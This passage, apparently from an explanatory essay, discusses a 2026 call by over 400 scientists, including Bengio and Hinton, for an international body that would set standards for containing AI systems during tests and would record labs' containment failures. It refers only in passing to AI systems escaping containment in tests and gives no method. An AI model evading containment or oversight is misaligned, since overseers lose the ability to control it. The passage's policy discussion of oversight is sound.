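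The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that the tools for deliberately pacing AI don't exist yet. Labs could take a simpler first step without them by reporting failures to contain AI systems during tests. On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international body to set standards for this containment and keep a record of failures. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that they want labs to disclose every such security incident to the body, which would eventually make it public. Labs could do that without giving up a training method or agreeing on who should build AGI. The disclosures would cover only what the labs noticed and chose to report, so inspectors would still have to check for other incidents.
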